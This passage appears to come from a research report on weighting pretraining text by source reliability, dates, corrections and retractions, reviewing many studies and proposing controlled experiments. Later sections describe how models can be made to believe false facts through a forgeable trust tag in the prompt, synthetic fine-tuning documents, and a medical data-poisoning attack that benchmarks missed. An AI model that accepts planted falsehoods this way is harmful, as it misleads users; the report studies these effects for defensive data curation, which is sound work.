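Experiments with invented biographies provide striking evidence for labels. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of people with random birthdays, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Because the facts were random, a model could learn them only by storing them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits it had stored. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording stored about 2 bits per parameter, while one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

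They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. One eighth of the tokens described the useful people, whose facts still appeared 100 times each. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. The amount of useful knowledge the model stored fell by up to a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would be a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. With more training, the drop shrank to a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times.

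Adding one special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. When the model saw each of these biographies 300 times with the token, it stored as much as it had from seeing each one 100 times without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own. They did not test real domain names in this experiment.

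The junk was no less true than the useful text, since both described made-up people in the same style. It was junk only because its facts were rarely repeated. When the researchers took the junk from just 1,000 people, so that the same facts recurred constantly, it did no harm even without a token. The token therefore helped the model identify facts that would recur. That is valuable, but it could work against careful sources, because a measurement that appears in one refereed paper resembles the junk, while a myth on a thousand websites resembles the useful biographies.

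### Random tags for reliable and unreliable definitions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing trust. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz".

In the first stage, the model read definitions that linked an alias to a person, each starting with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the reliable tag were always right. For example, one might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, and a separate document would give "queen" as the answer to what xyz did. The unreliable tag marked definitions that were always wrong, so one might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about abc described somebody else.

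In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases for new people, without any questions. Some definitions had the reliable tag and some had the other tag, but all were correct. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

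Several controls support this interpretation:

- The tags were random strings, and each repetition used new ones, so the model could not have known their meaning beforehand.
- The loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so the model had not simply memorised one group better.
- When both tags were right half the time in the first stage, the tag made no difference.

The researchers also tried a first stage in which 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model then relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen questions and answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. This is a small-scale example of credentialism, because the source's record outweighed direct evidence about the claim.

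Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger GPT-Neo models. In T5-3B, which has a different architecture, it appeared for questions about people but not about books and films. The effect weakened as the batches got larger and effectively vanished when each update used the whole dataset, though the models also learned less overall in those runs. Developers pretrain large models with large batches, so the effect could be weaker in those models.

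When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one, by a wider margin than before, but it did best with a brand-new tag. They could not explain this, because a model that had learned to trust the reliable tag should have done better with it than with an unknown one. When they merged the two stages, the model did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

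The mechanism is also uncertain. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag would change the model's parameters in a direction more similar to learning the matching answers than learning one with the other tag would, which may be why such definitions improved the answers more. A simple classifier could not identify from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias. The difference therefore seems to arise during learning, and probably not from the model retrieving and evaluating the source when it answers.

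*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related experiment in which two sources make conflicting claims about how chatbots behave. The training data shows which source is right for some of the chatbots, and the researchers test the model on the others. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models learned more from the reliable source in both studies, and suggests that they infer a source's reliability from how well its claims explain other training data.

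### Whether the model learns whom to trust

A model has learned whom to trust if it absorbs a claim more readily because the source has usually been right, when the claim's topic, style and frequency are held equal. The address experiments didn't control for topic, and topic labels worked as well as addresses. In the junk experiment, the two groups differed in how often their facts recurred, and neither was more truthful. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did control for topic, style and frequency, so their work is the best evidence that models learn whom to trust. But they fine-tuned models on artificial data, in which claims with one tag were always right and claims with another were always wrong.

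Real sources differ much less in reliability than those in the main experiment. A journal's claims might be right 90% of the time and a forum's 60%. A single label per site also has the same weakness as a single rating, because it covers pages of very different reliability.

During training, a model cannot check claims against the world, so a source can seem reliable only if its claims help to predict other documents. Suppose 70 of 100 documents about a food additive repeat a false rumour and 30 correct it. Claims from a site that spreads the rumour will help to predict more of the other documents than claims from a site that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. Labels alone would not prevent a large body of repeated error from outweighing a small body of reviewed text.

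A model can also learn to trust a label whether or not the labelled text is true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept whatever appeared inside a particular tag in its prompt, then tested it on false facts it had not seen in training. The model accepted 9% of them before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A measure of whether the model internally treated a statement as false was close to zero for statements inside the tag. Anyone able to write such a tag could make the model accept a falsehood. *Steerable by Design* proposes feeding the label through a separate channel that the text cannot alter, which would at least stop a web page or a user from forging it.

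A later warning may do little to undo a false claim that a model has learned from unreliable documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model applied most such claims in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Telling it that its fine-tuning had included something false, and asking it to answer from common sense, only slightly reduced its belief, although belief in the most absurd claims held up less well.

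Labelling is still worth trying, because it takes little work when the developer already has the review record and, unlike filtering, it discards no text. To test whether a model learns from review labels which documents to trust, a developer could train one model with correct labels and another with the same labels shuffled among documents on the same topic and of similar style. Both models would then get the same number of labels and the same clues about topic. If the first model learned more true claims and fewer false ones from new documents, the difference would have to come from the review record.

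## Using dates, corrections and retractions

A review record shows that somebody checked a document before publication, but not whether the document is still right. Mayors leave office, prices rise, and journals retract papers that passed peer review. Weights can account for such changes only if the developer knows how old a document is and whether anyone has corrected it since.

### What a document's date can mean

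Suppose a town council published a web page in 2016 that named its mayor, who served from 2015 to 2019. The council changed a phone number on the page in 2021, and a crawler saved the page in 2024. The page then has four dates: when it was published, changed and crawled, and when the mayor it names was in office.

| Date | In the example | Where to find it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 2016 | A dateline, a field in the page's code, the web address or a library database | Many pages state no date, and a site that changes software may re-date all its old pages |
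| Revised | 2021 | A "last updated" line, the server's reply to the crawler or a revision history | Any small edit resets it |
| Crawled | 2024 | The crawler's log | The page can be much older |
| Period described | 2015 to 2019 | The text, or a database of dated facts such as Wikidata | Few pages state when a fact stopped being true |

Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, trained a separate small model on the text available by the end of each year from 2013 to 2025, dating papers by publication year, patents by application year and web pages by crawl year. They wanted to keep later text out of earlier models. Crawl years suit that purpose because no page can be newer than the crawl that saved it, but they are much less suitable for favouring recent text.

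Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed how far apart the dates can be. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's versions each language model predicted best. The RedPajama model's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were pre-2023 versions from web crawls.

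Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, were best at predicting Wikipedia versions from that month. A model trained on the Pile without duplicates was best at predicting earlier versions, and its best date was less distinct. Repeating the right version can therefore make a model more current, and stray copies of old versions can make it less current.

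### The data-age experiment of 2023

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the age of their web text, with cut-offs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on examples from a single year and tested it on examples from every year, using two news tasks, two Twitter tasks and one science task.

Performance fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test, so a five-year gap would lower it by about two points. It fell most on the news tasks, by 0.59 and 0.73 points a year. The correlation between the size of the gap and the drop in performance averaged 0.61. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered performance more, by 2.84 points, but fine-tuning on examples from the test year did not make up for pretraining text from a different year.

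On tests from the Obama years, the model pretrained on 2022 text did worse than models pretrained on older text. However, performance fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. In models of 20 million parameters, the effect of the date gap almost disappeared, at 0.08 points a year.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern in newer data. They trained a 411-million-parameter model on each crawl year of three web corpora, starting with 2013. The models predicted text less well the further its year was from the training year, and again the decline was steeper for later years than for earlier ones. Some of this pattern reflects changes in the crawl. When Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, the number of sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two.

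### Training in date order, with date labels or in slices

A developer can use dates to order training documents without changing their weights. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and the other on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. The researchers then asked both models about 7,000 facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year.

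The shuffled model did best on facts from around 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on 2024, although its training text ran to 2024. Fabre and colleagues suspect that older facts had an advantage because they recur in crawl after crawl. The ordered model knew recent facts better but forgot more of the older ones, and the two did about equally well on general tests. The two runs covered different years, so the order may not explain the whole difference. *TiC-LM* (2025) also reports that models trained only on new crawls forget older ones, and that preventing this requires mixing some old text back in.

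Date labels may reduce the forgetting. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) was an early test in which a model was given the date of each text during pretraining. After further training on newer text, using a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch, the model performed about as well as a retrained one and lost no older knowledge.

Whether a model learns to use date labels depends on the order of the training text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies of people who changed jobs between 2000 and 2024. Each record began with a phrase such as "In 2010". When the researchers shuffled the records, conflicting employers for the same person appeared close together, so a model had to use the year to predict the right one. In date order, neighbouring records mostly agreed, so the year added little information,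 and the model answered questions about earlier years badly. However, models trained in date order later needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new or changed fact. A developer who wants a model to know both past and present therefore has reason to shuffle dated text, though the model will then be slower to learn new facts.

Training a separate model on each period prevents later text from influencing answers about earlier years. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 480 million parameters on two-year slices of educational web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about 2018, their system combines the models trained on text up to 2018 and ignores the rest. This gave up to 15% fewer errors in which the answer came from a later year. On eight general tests, the best combination averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text. Each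 slice held only 9 to 25 billion of the 100 billion tokens, which probably explains much of the lower average. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between unrestricted models and those restricted to text up to a given date narrows substantially as models get larger. Faro and colleagues also acknowledge that they dated text by when it was crawled, which often differs from when it was written.

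### How models choose among dated facts

Ordinary models learn some dates without any of these methods. Given "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", a model can answer Real Madrid, and with 2020 it can answer Juventus. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) blocked or replaced parts of the internal activity of four open models to see how the year affects the answer. They found two routes, and most questions involve both. The year changes the model's internal representation of Ronaldo to favour the club he played for at that time, and the model also uses the year directly when it predicts the club. The researchers studied only facts that the models had already answered correctly for at least two different years, so the results explain how models select an answer but don't show how often they select the right one.

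Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested 18 models on 2,003 facts with known start and end dates. They checked whether a model gave the answer a higher probability after a right date than after a wrong one. The best model did so 83% of the time, but no model got every comparison right for more than about 6% of the facts. The second measure is strict, because each fact had on average 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones. Models can evidently retain both an old fact and its replacement, which is a reason to keep old text and date it. But they confuse the dates too often for a developer to rely on dating alone.

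### What a recency weight gains and loses

Recency weighting gives newer documents more weight. One simple rule halves a document's weight at regular intervals:

$$\lambda(a)=2^{-a/h}$$

Here *a* is the document's age in years and *h* is the half-life. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes a similar rule, in which the probability of sampling news from a five-year window fell exponentially with age.

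| Half-life | Weight of a two-year-old page | Weight of a ten-year-old page |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 0.87 | 0.50 |

With a half-life of two years, a two-year-old page counts sixteen times as much as a ten-year-old one. Suppose 20 ten-year-old pages and 5 two-year-old pages differ on who the mayor is, and another 20 old pages and 5 newer ones differ on how many people died in a flood ten years ago. In each case, the old pages have a total weight of 20 × 0.03125, or 0.625, and the newer ones have 5 × 0.5, or 2.5.

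| Question | Old pages | Newer pages | Weight on the right answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is mayor now? | The former mayor | The present mayor | 20% | 80% |
| How many died in the flood? | 12, which is right | 21, a copying error | 80% | 20% |

The decay rule shifts weight toward the right mayor but away from the right death toll for the flood. It would also help with prices, opening hours and sports teams, which change as mayors do, but it would harm most historical text. Setting a minimum weight of 0.25 doesn't solve the problem, because it would put 33% of the weight on the right mayor and 67% on the right death toll. A developer would do better to apply the decay only to subjects that change quickly, or only to pages with a newer version.

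Giving old pages less weight can keep a model from learning facts that appear only on those pages. A fact on 100 ten-year-old pages would have the same total weight as one on about three new pages. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies suggest that models need far more than three exposures to store a fact reliably.

Using the crawl date instead of the date of writing can reverse the effect of the rule. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) notes that FineWeb-Edu deliberately keeps copies of the same page from different crawls. If a crawler saved a page when it was new and once a year for the next ten years, the eleven copies would have weights of 1, 0.71, 0.5 and so on, for a total of 3.3. The page should have a weight of 0.03 based on its date of writing, so it would get about a hundred times its intended weight and more than three times the weight of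 a page written this year.

Recency weighting also favours text written by machines. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two of their corpora. The estimated share of machine-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Detectors make mistakes, but phrases typical of chatbots followed the same trend. The average educational score of FineWeb's pages hardly changed over the years, so a filter based on that score may not offset the increase.

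Training runs support a mild preference for recent text. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all FineWeb text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The second group usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. The researchers advise sampling old text less without discarding it, and using recent test data to decide how much. Testing on the latest year's data identified the better of the two models in 97% of cases. For web pages, testing on data five years old did so in only 51%, about the rate expected by chance.

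### Official errors that outlast their corrections

A document's age is a rough guide to whether it is out of date, and an official correction is a much better one. The European Union corrects its laws by publishing a corrigendum, a notice of how a passage should read, while the original text stays online unchanged. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, October 2026) tested whether such corrections reach training data and models, using methods and predictions registered in advance.

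EurlexResources is a dataset of EU acts for training legal models. Gracia searched it for passages that a corrigendum had changed in only the French, Italian or English version of an act. The search could tell the wrong wording from the right one for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset had the wrong wording for 1,989 of these (95.5%). A high figure is unsurprising because the dataset holds the acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked.

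In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 changed a rule's meaning or scope, a figure, a cross-reference or the responsible authority. The number is 20 without changes of scope, the most debatable kind. The French text of one directive, for example, required people to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. At least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors also appeared in FineWeb-2, a web corpus, 113 of them on sites other than the EU's own.

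Gracia also searched a sample of English web pages for known errors in internet standards. At least 60 of 2,321 verified errors appeared in pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported. When Gracia counted from the date the error record was last updated, only 2 remained, mainly because a software migration in 2019 had re-dated many records. The count of 60 relies on crawl dates, so some of those pages may have been written before the errors were reported.

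Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors that had been corrected, without giving them any documents. Of the 127 answers that gave only one version, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. In a second test, Gracia showed the models both passages and asked them to choose the one that applies.

| Information given with the two passages | Models chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
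| Name of the act and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, plus a date and "original text" or "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second when there were no labels, but were right 99% to 100% of the time with labels. The smallest model was right 65% of the time with labels. The labelled test was easy because the prompt stated that one passage came from a corrigendum and the label showed which. The result is a good reason to record corrections and supply them when a model is used. Gracia put the labels only in the prompt and trained no model on labelled text, so the result doesn't show whether labels in the training data would work.

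The study has other weaknesses. Six of its controls failed:

- The search rule for EU law was right in only 24 of 30 test cases. Gracia changed it after seeing the results, and it then passed 30 of 30 new cases, so the 95.5% depends on the revised rule.
- An attempt to estimate how common the errors are on the web failed its control twice, and Gracia replaced it with the minimum counts above.
- The rule for matching retracted papers got 25 of 30. Gracia kept the rule and measured its precision on 150 new cases.
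- Two attempts to study papers that cite retracted work failed, with 19 of 30 and 24 of 32.

One AI model, Claude, did all the reading and classifying. Two other AI systems replaced the lawyer who was supposed to review the severity ratings, and a law student checked only the examples and a few other items. For three steps, the public time stamp on the plan came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

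Gracia predicted that a legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources would prefer the wrong wording at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model it was built from. But the legal model preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the wrong answers came from these datasets. Gracia also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measurement instrument used in the study and sells knowledge tools to businesses. The counts for EU law are the most trustworthy part of the study, because anyone can compare the published data with the official texts.

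### Retracted papers

Gracia searched peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted (withdrawn after publication) before December 2022, and estimated that the corpus contains about 12,200 of them. The corpus did not mention the retraction for 79% of the papers in a checked sample.

Most of these papers had presumably passed peer review, so a developer who gives refereed papers triple weight would triple the weight of the retracted ones too. But retracted findings are not always false, since a plagiarised paper may still be accurate. Among the raw matches, 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results and 22% a paper mill or manipulated review, while 11% cited plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication.

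Language models seldom recognise that an article has been retracted, even when it is well known. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models described 82%, 84% and 88% of them as not retracted. When the models recognised a retraction, the detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong.

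All three models recognised the same 14 articles, whereas independent guessing would have produced an overlap of about 0.5, so the correct answers were not just guesses. The models raised only 55 false alarms in about 49,000 usable answers about the full texts of articles that journals had not retracted. They seem to have learned about a few retractions and otherwise relied on the text in front of them. Three articles in that comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models got eight of nine answers about them right. As in Gracia's test, the models did much better with a visible label than from memory.

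### Joining a corpus to correction records

A developer can find many of these documents before training, because the institutions that issue corrections publish them in structured form.

1. Store the dates separately. Each document needs its own fields for the dates of writing, revision and crawling and for the period it describes, with a note of where each date came from. Missing dates stay unknown.
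2. Find an identifier. Papers have DOIs, EU acts have CELEX numbers, and internet standards have RFC numbers. If a paper's DOI is missing, the developer can match it by title and year. Gracia did this for unique titles of at least 30 characters, and 145 of 150 checked matches were right. At that rate, dropping all 12,651 raw matches would remove about 420 papers by mistake, so doubtful matches need a second check.
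3. Download the correction records. Crossref distributes the Retraction Watch database of retractions, EUR-Lex links EU acts to their corrigenda and consolidated versions, and the RFC Editor publishes errata in machine-readable form. The developer should save the date of each download.
4. Search for the faulty passage as well as the document. Identifiers will miss most copies of an EU act on other websites, but a search for the old wording can find them.
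5. Choose a remedy that fits the correction. The developer can replace an EU act with its consolidated version and correct the faulty sentence in a standard. A paper with unreliable results should get a weight of zero, or at least a retraction notice at the top and no extra weight for peer review. Keeping the notice in the corpus gives the model a chance to learn of the retraction, since the paper's claims may survive in news reports. For a duplicate publication, removing the extra copy is enough.
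6. Apply the remedy to everything derived from the document, including translations, summaries and synthetic questions.
7. Repeat the join before each training run, because a journal may have retracted a paper since the last one.

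## Testing whether weighting makes a model more accurate

Most of the experiments described so far used a model's loss or average test score to evaluate training text. Neither measures factuality, which is how often a model's statements about the world are true. If a developer triples the weight of refereed papers and the average score rises, the papers helped, but possibly for a reason other than the refereeing.

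### What an average score can hide

Reviewed text differs from other text in many ways besides having been reviewed. Refereed papers are mostly about science and medicine, which are also common subjects in benchmarks. Encyclopedia articles state more facts per page than forum threads, and textbooks often contain exercises that look like exam questions.

Even edited texts also vary in length. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) compares Norwegian models trained with and without publishers' books and newspapers. Both the books and the newspapers tended to improve test scores, while fiction seemed to lower them. The books average about 37,000 words and the newspaper items about 190. Fiction makes up 29% of the words in the books, and its editors have no reason to check whether the events happened. Editing is therefore only one of several possible reasons for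 the gains.

An average can also stay the same while a model becomes less accurate. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Carew reports in a JournalFeed summary that replacing 0.001% of the data made inaccurate answers about 5% more likely. Yet the altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks.

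The size of the effect is uncertain, because the p-value was 0.038. NYU Langone explains that the attack targeted medical topics, so the false text was also more concentrated than its overall share suggests. But if benchmarks can miss the harm from adding falsehoods, they can also miss the benefit of giving them less weight.

### A comparison that separates review from topic

A fair test starts with two pools of text, one reviewed and one unreviewed, that match in subject, date, length, style and number of factual statements per page. Suppose each pool holds 5 billion tokens and every training run uses 100 billion. The developer gives each pool a weight of either 5% (one pass) or 15% (three passes) and fills the rest of every run with the same kind of web text.

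| | Unreviewed pool at 5% | Unreviewed pool at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed pool at 5% | 90% web text | 80% web text |
| Reviewed pool at 15% | 80% web text | 70% web text |

Let A(r, u) be the model's accuracy when the reviewed pool has a weight of r% and the unreviewed pool u%. The advantage of extra reviewed text over extra unreviewed text is

$$[A(15,5)-A(5,5)]-[A(5,15)-A(5,5)]=A(15,5)-A(5,15)$$

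Both mixtures on the right contain the same amounts of web text, repetition and text on the chosen subjects. Of the other two mixtures, A(5,5) shows whether extra text from either pool helps more than ordinary web text, and A(15,15) shows whether extra reviewed text still helps a model also trained on a lot of unreviewed text.

The reviewed and unreviewed pools should differ in accuracy. Weighting doesn't show the model which documents were reviewed, so review can help only if the reviewed text is more often right. Researchers should therefore check a sample of claims from each pool before training. If the pools are equally accurate, there is little reason to expect a gain.

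Each mixture also needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each mixture gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures' average scores is s√(2/n). If s is 1 point, three runs per mixture give a standard error of 0.8 points, so a one-point gain could easily be noise. Eight runs per mixture would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Testing four mixtures would then take 32 runs, slightly more than the 28 models that Longpre and colleagues trained in 2023.

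### What to ask the models

**Rare facts.** The developer can choose facts that appear equally often in both pools and only a few times in each. A model may have partly learned such a fact without giving it as its first answer. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. The model's first answer was right 13% of the time, but the right answer was among its most probable answers 32% of the time. A test should record both figures, because weighting could make the right answer more probable without putting it first.

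**Common misconceptions.** Many tests compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose half the documents give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among five wrong ones. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. It rates the right answer higher in every comparison, even though it is as likely to answer wrongly as correctly.

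Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained a model of 86 million parameters on right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The right solution won 87% of the comparisons, but it had only 59% of the probability when Krestnikov counted every wrong solution that the data generator could have produced. A test of misconceptions should likewise add up the probabilities of all the plausible wrong answers.

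**Disputed claims.** Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how often Google's PaLM 2 models agreed with professional fact-checkers. They collected 20,871 claims, including one that scribbling on a banknote makes it invalid. Fact-checkers had judged 1,710 of them true and 12,515 false, and the rest had other verdicts, such as "satire". The researchers gave each model the date and country, then asked whether the claim was true.

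| Model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| PaLM 2 S | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| PaLM 2 L | 83% | 77% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two middle columns, so random guessing scores 50%. By ordinary accuracy, the smallest model would have scored higher than the largest, at about 85% compared with about 78%, because most of the claims were false and the smallest model rejected nearly all of them.

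The results also depended on the scoring method. PaLM 2 S scored 72% when the researchers read its written answers and 77% when they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Many of the effects of weighting reported so far are smaller than this five-point difference.

Bashlovkina and colleagues compared models of different sizes without varying the training data, so their results don't show the effect of weighting. Their measure also treats agreement with a fact-checker as correct even if the fact-checker is wrong. A developer who gives fact-checkers' articles more weight would be training the model on the test's answers, so they would have to remove the articles behind the test from the training data, including copies on other sites.

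**Willingness to say "I don't know".** The developer should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reviewed text weighted up | 48 | 22 | 30 |

The second model has two fewer right answers but makes less than half as many false statements. The developer can then instruct it to guess on the 30 questions it declined. If it gets 2 of them right, it can answer as many questions correctly as the ordinary model and is better at declining those it would get wrong. If it gets 15 right, it was declining questions it had a fair chance of answering correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained to decline questions they can't answer can become "lazy" in this way. Pretrained models rarely decline questions, so every model in the comparison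 would first need the same fine-tuning.

### Results that would credit review

The strongest evidence for review would be a clear gain for A(15,5) over A(5,15) that comes from questions on which the two pools conflict. Suppose the reviewed text is right on 160 of 200 such questions and the unreviewed text on the other 40. If the change in weights moves 30% of the model's answers from the unreviewed version to the reviewed one, the model gains 48 right answers and loses 12, for a net gain of 36, because the reviewed text is right more often.

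On questions where both pools are right, models trained on the two mixtures should do about equally well. If the model with more reviewed text does better on those questions too, the reviewed text is probably easier to learn from, perhaps because it is clearer. That would be a good reason to use it, but the developer might get the same benefit from clear, unreviewed text. If 15% of either pool helps equally, the gain comes from the subject matter. If the gain appears only on multiple-choice questions, it probably comes from their format.

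Even the best result would not show whether referees improved the papers or only picked ones that were already good. A developer could test this by comparing published papers with their preprints, which have the same authors and subjects, but the texts would be so similar that any difference in accuracy would probably be small. To test the effect of authorship instead, the developer could compare unreviewed posts by known specialists with matched posts by other people.

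### The experiments that come closest

None of the experiments closest to this design changed only whether documents were reviewed or only who wrote them. They provide good evidence about the effects of frequency, relevance and the presentation of facts, but very little about whether review itself makes a pretrained model more accurate.

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version of weighting by further training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone. They then had it continue short prompts and counted how many of the names, places and other named entities it produced were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article.

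| Further training | Named-entity error | Continuations supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia, with the article's title before each sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, with loss only on the second half of each sentence | 31.6% | 7.6% |

Further training on Wikipedia made no difference to the model's error, while adding article titles to the text cut it by about a third. Lee and colleagues explain that training software cuts articles into pieces, so a model may be trained on "He previously served as a U.S. senator" without the text that identifies "he". Giving such a fragment extra weight teaches the model little. Always choosing the most probable next token also helped more than the Wikipedia training, reducing the original model's error from 52.4% to 39.9%, but it made the text very repetitive.

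The original training data already included Wikipedia, and the researchers had no matched unreviewed text for comparison. They also checked facts against Wikipedia, so a correct name that the article omitted counted as an error. The error rate still tracked human judgement fairly well. Across 200 continuations, its correlation was −0.77 with one expert's verdicts, but only −0.46 with a majority vote that included two ordinary annotators.

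Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a cheaper way to test how documents affect what a model learns. Their recipe requires an open model whose developers saved copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and recorded the order of the documents:

1. Find questions that the model starts to answer correctly at a certain checkpoint and continues to answer correctly afterwards.
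2. Search the text it read just before that checkpoint for documents related to those questions.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones.
4. Return to the previous checkpoint, repeat that part of training, and ask the questions again.

The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they first replaced the documents that mentioned both names. Accuracy fell but remained 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name. These documents made up 17% to 44% of the text.

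One experiment used keyword search to find documents related to chosen questions from MMLU. Replacing those documents reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions from 85% to 47%. The reverse experiment used questions that the model would otherwise learn only later. Moving related documents earlier in training raised accuracy on these questions from 14% to 54%.

These effects are far larger than the variation between identical training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 points on the 85% figure. The researchers attribute this variation to noise from spreading the work across many processors. A developer who relied on one run of each kind could easily mistake such noise for a small effect of review.

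Nadkarni and colleagues chose documents by relevance, and many of those they found did not contain enough information to answer the question. But a developer could use the same method to test review by replacing unreviewed documents about a fact with reviewed documents about the same fact. Each repeated stretch of training lasted only 150 to 500 steps, so running it eight times would take little compute. The stretches came from early in training, when these models learned most of the tested facts, so the results might differ later in training.

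### When training documents disagree

Studies of conflicting facts help predict when weighting would work. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on problems that appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model moderately favoured the right solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave the two solutions about equal probability. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although they slightly favoured the right answer over a false rule of a different kind.

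When a consistent error outnumbered the truth, the model usually preferred the error. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. Weighting could counter this. If a fifth of the documents on a subject are reviewed and right, and the rest repeat the same error, giving the reviewed ones four times the weight would make the two versions equally frequent in training. This would work even if the text didn't show which documents had been reviewed. If the reviewed documents were the wrong ones, weighting them would spread the error just as easily.

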